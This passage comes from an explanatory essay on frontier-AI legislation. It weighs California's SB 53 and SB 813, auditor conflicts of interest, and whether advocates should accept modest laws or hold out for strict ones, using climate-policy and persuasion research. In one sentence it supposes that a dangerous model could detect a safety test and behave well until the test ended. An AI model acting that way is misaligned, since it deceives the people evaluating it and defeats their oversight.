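Winning that support could leave victims without compensation. If a customer used a certified model to cause a disaster, victims could not sue a developer that had merely been careless. Ball replies that lawsuits compensate people inefficiently, since only about half of the money reaches victims, but his plan includes no fund to replace that half. He does suggest limiting the protection to smaller disasters, which would keep the threat of lawsuits for the catastrophes that frontier laws are meant to prevent.

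Competition could also favour the most lenient regulator. To guard against this, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent regulator's licence, and all its clients would then lose their legal protection. Developers would therefore have reason to avoid a regulator known for being lax. With so few developers, though, one revocation could expose a large part of the industry to lawsuits at once, so the commission might hesitate to revoke a licence.

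California has adopted the licensing idea without the legal protection. SB 813 requires the state to set up a system by 2028 for designating private verifiers, but no developer has to hire one. A court may consider an audit as evidence without treating it as decisive. An earlier draft would have created a new commission and two levels of safety standards, and technology trade associations opposed it. The final version had neither, and the Senate approved it 37 to 0, compared with 31 to 7 for an earlier version. Because the system is voluntary, developers pay nothing unless they use it, but it also protects nobody by itself. It could still make a later audit requirement cheaper, because trained and vetted auditors would already exist.

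#### When developers pay their auditors

An auditor who depends on a developer for income has a reason to be lenient. A narrow law makes this worse because auditors have so few clients. If four firms split the audits of ten developers evenly, each would have two or three clients, and losing one could cost it a third or half of its income from these audits.

Even an unpaid investigator may depend on the company's help. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that METR used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. METR still published embarrassing findings, so the credits evidently didn't keep it quiet. But a company could refuse to provide such help for the next investigation.

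SB 813 lets verifiers accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, as long as the fees don't depend on the results. This stops companies from paying more for a favorable assessment, but verifiers still have a reason to please companies that might hire them again. A New York bill would let officials bar a verifier's employees from working for a frontier developer for some time after they leave. Ball suggests making staff sell their shares in AI companies and limiting how many staff come from the industry. Such limits would shrink an already small pool of experts.

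The state could also collect the audit fee as a levy and choose the auditor itself. In the earlier example, ten developers would still pay $2 million, plus administrative costs, but none could replace a strict auditor with a friendlier one. This would probably improve the audits more than a higher fee would. But developers may resist it more than the fee itself, since they would have to open their records to someone they did not choose.

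## Should lawmakers take a modest law now or hold out for a strict one?

Even a well-designed strict bill may fail this year when a modest one could pass. The formula for a bill's expected value treats each bill as a single attempt, but a law also changes what legislators can pass afterwards. Advocates disagree about whether a modest first law like SB 53 makes a strict one more or less likely.

### What a modest law does on its own

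Some people want an international ban on superintelligence until somebody can prove it safe, and think no modest law would adequately address the risk of human extinction. Mandatory tests would probably not catch a model capable of killing everyone, because it could detect a test and behave well until it ended. Publishing safety frameworks helps little if the frameworks are poor and companies abandon them when they become inconvenient.

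People who want a strict law can still welcome modest ones. If companies must publish test results and can't punish whistleblowers, the public is more likely to learn when a model does something alarming. A government can't enforce a ban unless it knows who can train the banned models. A small office that reads incident reports today could oversee stricter rules later.

Backing a modest law mainly takes up these advocates' time. A group that spends a year lobbying for a disclosure rule can't spend that year lobbying for a ban. But a public statement in support of SB 53 took such groups very little time, and no stricter bill was competing with it.

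Others think strict rules would be premature because nobody can measure the risks well yet. Newsom asked for rules based on evidence when he vetoed SB 1047, and Winter and Bullock want governments to learn to regulate competently before they regulate heavily. Under an approval rule, officials must decide which models are safe. If they draw the line badly, they may block harmless models or approve dangerous ones, and companies pay for the review either way.

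Both groups agree that measurement is poor, but they disagree about whether the public or developers should bear the risk of a mistake while it improves. A law that collects good information should appeal to both, but bad information could be worse than none. If California's first summary under SB 53 lists hardly any incidents because the definitions are narrow, opponents of stricter rules will be able to cite it as evidence against them.

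### Does a small step lead to a bigger one?

Psychologists have found that people who agree to a small request are sometimes more likely to agree to a larger one later, a pattern called the foot-in-the-door effect. The evidence is mixed even for individuals. Beaman and colleagues pooled the research in 1983 and found that some results went in the opposite direction. A later meta-analysis, *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, reports a correlation of 0.17 under the best conditions and describes it as small. If half of all people agreed overall, that would mean about 58 percent agreed after a small first request and 42 percent agreed without one. This difference isn't negligible, but a person deciding on a favour is a poor model of a legislature, where members change and opponents lobby between one bill and the next.

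Political scientists have more relevant evidence on policy feedback, meaning the ways a law changes later politics. Larsen (2019), in *Policy Feedback Effects on Mass Publics*, reviewed 65 published studies and found that effects on the public varied greatly and were larger for political participation than for other outcomes. Much of this research concerns social programmes, whose recipients can see the benefits. The main benefit of a frontier AI law is preventing disasters, which is harder to see, so any feedback will probably come more from companies, auditors and officials than from voters.

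Climate policy is a closer comparison, because a carbon price, like a strict AI rule, imposes visible costs on powerful companies. *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017) uses the experience of Germany and California to explain how governments can make policy stricter in stages. Each early policy should remove an obstacle to the next one. For example, subsidies make solar power cheaper and create companies that profit from stricter rules on coal. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) likewise argues that the first policies should focus on building interest groups that will support later ones.

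In *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing* (2022), Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff examined whether 15 countries that had adopted a national carbon price by the end of 2020 had followed such a sequence. They sorted climate policies into eight types, such as regulations, subsidies and carbon pricing, and recorded when each country first used each type in each of six sectors. In 12 of the 15 countries, carbon pricing tended to come last. It followed the other policies by about five years on average in the EU countries and 18 years in Canada.

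They also counted how many of the 48 possible combinations of policy type and sector each country had used. Countries that adopted a carbon price in a given year had used about 11 more combinations than countries that didn't. Those with more policies also tended to start with a higher carbon price, although this result was less robust.

This is the best available evidence that modest policies lead to strict ones, but it isn't proof. Part of the association weakened when Linsenmeier and colleagues accounted for differences between countries, such as wealth and fossil fuel reserves, and they say it isn't necessarily causal. A government that already plans a carbon price may adopt milder policies first to prepare for it. The sample also leaves out Norway, Sweden, Finland, Denmark and Poland, all early adopters of carbon pricing, because the data on their other policies were incomplete. By 2020,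 several of the largest emitters had as many kinds of climate policy as the adopters once had, but still no national carbon price.

Starting with a modest law doesn't remove the need for a strict one later. *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization* simulates American climate policy and finds that a government that begins with subsidies still needs penalties of similar size later. Governments often begin with subsidies anyway because, as Peng explains in *What About Emissions?*, the benefits are concentrated, while the costs of a carbon price are easy to see.

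AI disclosure laws lack an important part of this mechanism, because requiring a developer to publish a framework creates no industry that would profit from a stricter rule. An audit requirement does create one, because auditors earn fees from it. It is therefore probably a better first step than its direct effect on safety suggests. But those auditors might later defend a weak audit rule against a plan for government testing that would replace them. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner (2017), in *Policy Sequencing toward Decarbonization*, warn of similar problems in climate policy, where early measures can overpay the companies they support and lock in the wrong approach.

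Lawmakers can also make a modest law easier to tighten later. *Starting low, reaching high?*, a study of EU climate and energy policies by Leipprand, Flachsland and Pahle, suggests controlling costs, compensating reluctant parties and encouraging officials to learn from experience. AI legislators could do the last of these cheaply, for instance by requiring a public review of a disclosure law after two years.

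### How a modest law can get in the way

A modest measure can reduce support for a strict one by making people think somebody has dealt with the problem. In one of six survey experiments that tested this, 70 percent of participants supported a carbon tax of $40 a ton when it was the only policy on offer. When they were also offered a painless option, automatically enrolling households in a renewable energy plan, support for the tax fell to 55 percent, even though they could choose both.

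In another experiment, a painless energy policy cut support for a carbon tax from 45 to 26 percent. A painless policy on retirement savings had no effect, so people weren't just reluctant to adopt two policies at once. People with policy expertise were also affected. Among graduates of a public policy school, about half of whom had held jobs that influenced policy, 76 percent supported the tax if asked about it first, compared with 59 percent if asked about the painless policy first.

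These choices were hypothetical, and several comparisons were not statistically significant. But when the researchers told participants how little the painless policy would achieve, support for the tax rose from 60 to 72 percent, and support for the painless policy barely changed. Supporters of a modest AI law should therefore admit how modest it is, though politicians are more likely to present it as a major achievement.

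Support for a strict law can weaken even if lawmakers refuse a modest one, because companies can regulate themselves. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. Modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less eager for strict government rules, especially when every company in an industry joined. Most leading AI developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, and these may weaken support for a strict law while legislators hold out for one.

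#### When today's law becomes the alternative

Even if nobody becomes complacent, a modest law lowers the limit on how strict a bill a reluctant governor will accept. In the earlier model, where bills lie on a scale from 0 to 10, a governor whose favourite point is 3 would accept any bill below 6 if there were no law. But if legislators have already passed a law at 2, the governor will accept nothing above 4, because 4 is as far from 3 as the existing law is.

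The modest law has lowered the limit by 2, an amount equal to its own stringency. To make up for that, it would have to move the governor's favourite point by half as much, from 3 to 4, perhaps by revealing dangers or showing that compliance is cheap. A very mild law lowers the limit only slightly, so a small shift would make up for it. Real bills have many parts, so the loss may be smaller than in this model. A modest law also protects people in the meantime.

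Buisseret and Bernhardt, in *Dynamics of Policymaking*, analyse a more general model in which nobody knows who will hold power later. They find that an agenda-setter should take less than they could get now if the people who will later propose and veto changes are likely to agree, whether for or against reform. Otherwise, the agenda-setter should take what is available.

The example above shows why a reformer might hold back when future politicians favour reform. A reformer should also hold back when they oppose it, though the reason is less obvious. A more ambitious law can let them pass a weaker replacement. Suppose a future legislature wants no law and the governor's favourite point is 2. If the existing law is at 3.9, the governor will accept a replacement as weak as 0.1. If it is at 3, the governor will accept nothing weaker than 1.

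Preemption can do much more damage, since a weak federal law may also stop states from passing stricter ones. Critics raised this objection to Anthropic's draft. A modest state law doesn't prevent other states from passing stricter laws, as the Illinois audits show.

An expiry date also limits the damage. Once a law lapses, the governor again compares new bills with no law at all, and the limit in the example returns to 6. But legislators may fail to agree on a replacement, and the public would then lose even the modest protection.

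### Asking for more than one expects to get

A sponsor can also introduce a strict bill in the hope of settling for a medium one. Psychologists call a related tactic "door in the face": making a large request, expecting a refusal and then asking for less. *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (2012), a meta-analysis covering 35 years of research, finds that people agree to the smaller request more often after a large one (a correlation of 0.126), but the effect on whether they carry it out is smaller and not statistically significant (0.052). *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* adds that the tactic works only if the smaller request follows quickly. Newsom signed SB 53 a year after he vetoed SB 1047, so this effect probably had little to do with his decision to sign.

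Ordinary bargaining is a better reason to start high. Suppose the legislature and a governor whose favourite point is 2 split the difference. A bill at 3.9, which the governor would have signed, then becomes a law at 2.95, and a bill at 5.8 becomes a law at 3.9. For a bill at 8, the compromise would be 5, above the governor's limit of 4, so the sponsor would get nothing. A higher opening demand helps only up to a point, and the sponsor doesn't know where that point is.

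New York's RAISE Act is consistent with this account, since Governor Hochul negotiated a weaker version of the bill, but nobody can tell whether a milder original bill would have led to an even milder law.

Opponents of high opening demands worry that they damage a group's credibility. Legislators may stop negotiating with a group if they think it will never be satisfied, and critics can keep quoting its most extreme bill for years. A bluff also stops working once everyone expects the sponsor to retreat.

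Senator Wiener is a counterexample, since he got SB 53 passed after SB 1047 failed. But he had negotiated over the first bill and based the second on the governor's expert report, so legislators could see that he was willing to compromise. Someone who wants a ban and refuses to compromise might fare worse. If they do endorse a disclosure law, a few listeners may be confused, but most people can understand wanting a small improvement now and a large one later.

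### When each strategy does better

A modest law is easiest to justify when it doesn't compete with a stricter bill and leaves other legislatures free to go further. Most state transparency laws meet both conditions. Holding out makes more sense when the modest option is a weak federal bill that broadly preempts state laws and has no expiry date, especially if states are about to pass something stronger.

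The choice also depends on how soon lawmakers expect the danger. Suppose a modest law would prevent 10 units of harm a year and a strict law would prevent 50. Suppose also that lawmakers would pass the strict law in year five if they rejected the modest one, but that accepting it would make them complacent and delay the strict law until year eight.

| Years counted | Harm prevented by accepting | Harm prevented by holding out |
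|---|---:|---:|
| 5 | 50 | 0 |
| 6 | 60 | 50 |
| 7 | 70 | 100 |
| 10 | 180 | 250 |

Holding out for a strict law does better than taking a modest one only after a little more than six years. If the modest law prevents almost nothing, as some supporters of a ban believe, holding out does better soon after the strict law takes effect. But someone who expects superintelligence in three years gains nothing by waiting five years for a strict law, so for them holding out makes sense only if a strict law is possible very soon.

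Gradual tightening may also be too slow for that person. The climate sequences took five to 18 years, and American drug law started with a weak law in 1906 and became much stricter only in 1938 and 1962. AI legislation has moved faster so far, with Illinois requiring audits within a year of California's first frontier law. But an annual audit is a much smaller step than an approval rule.

Waiting is more attractive when political will is rising. The Hugging Face break-in hardly changed poll results, but it led to new bills and a change in OpenAI's position. Hashim expects the new Congress to pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act in early 2027. If he is right, supporters of strict rules would have been unwise to accept a weak federal law in the last weeks of 2026.

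If he is wrong about President Trump, supporters of a strict law could be waiting until a new president takes office in January 2029. The incoming Democratic majorities and Trump seem to disagree about AI, and in Buisseret and Bernhardt's model, it is better to accept a modest law now when future proposers and vetoers disagree. Supporters who accept one can still keep a strict bill ready for the next serious incident, as the drug reformers did.
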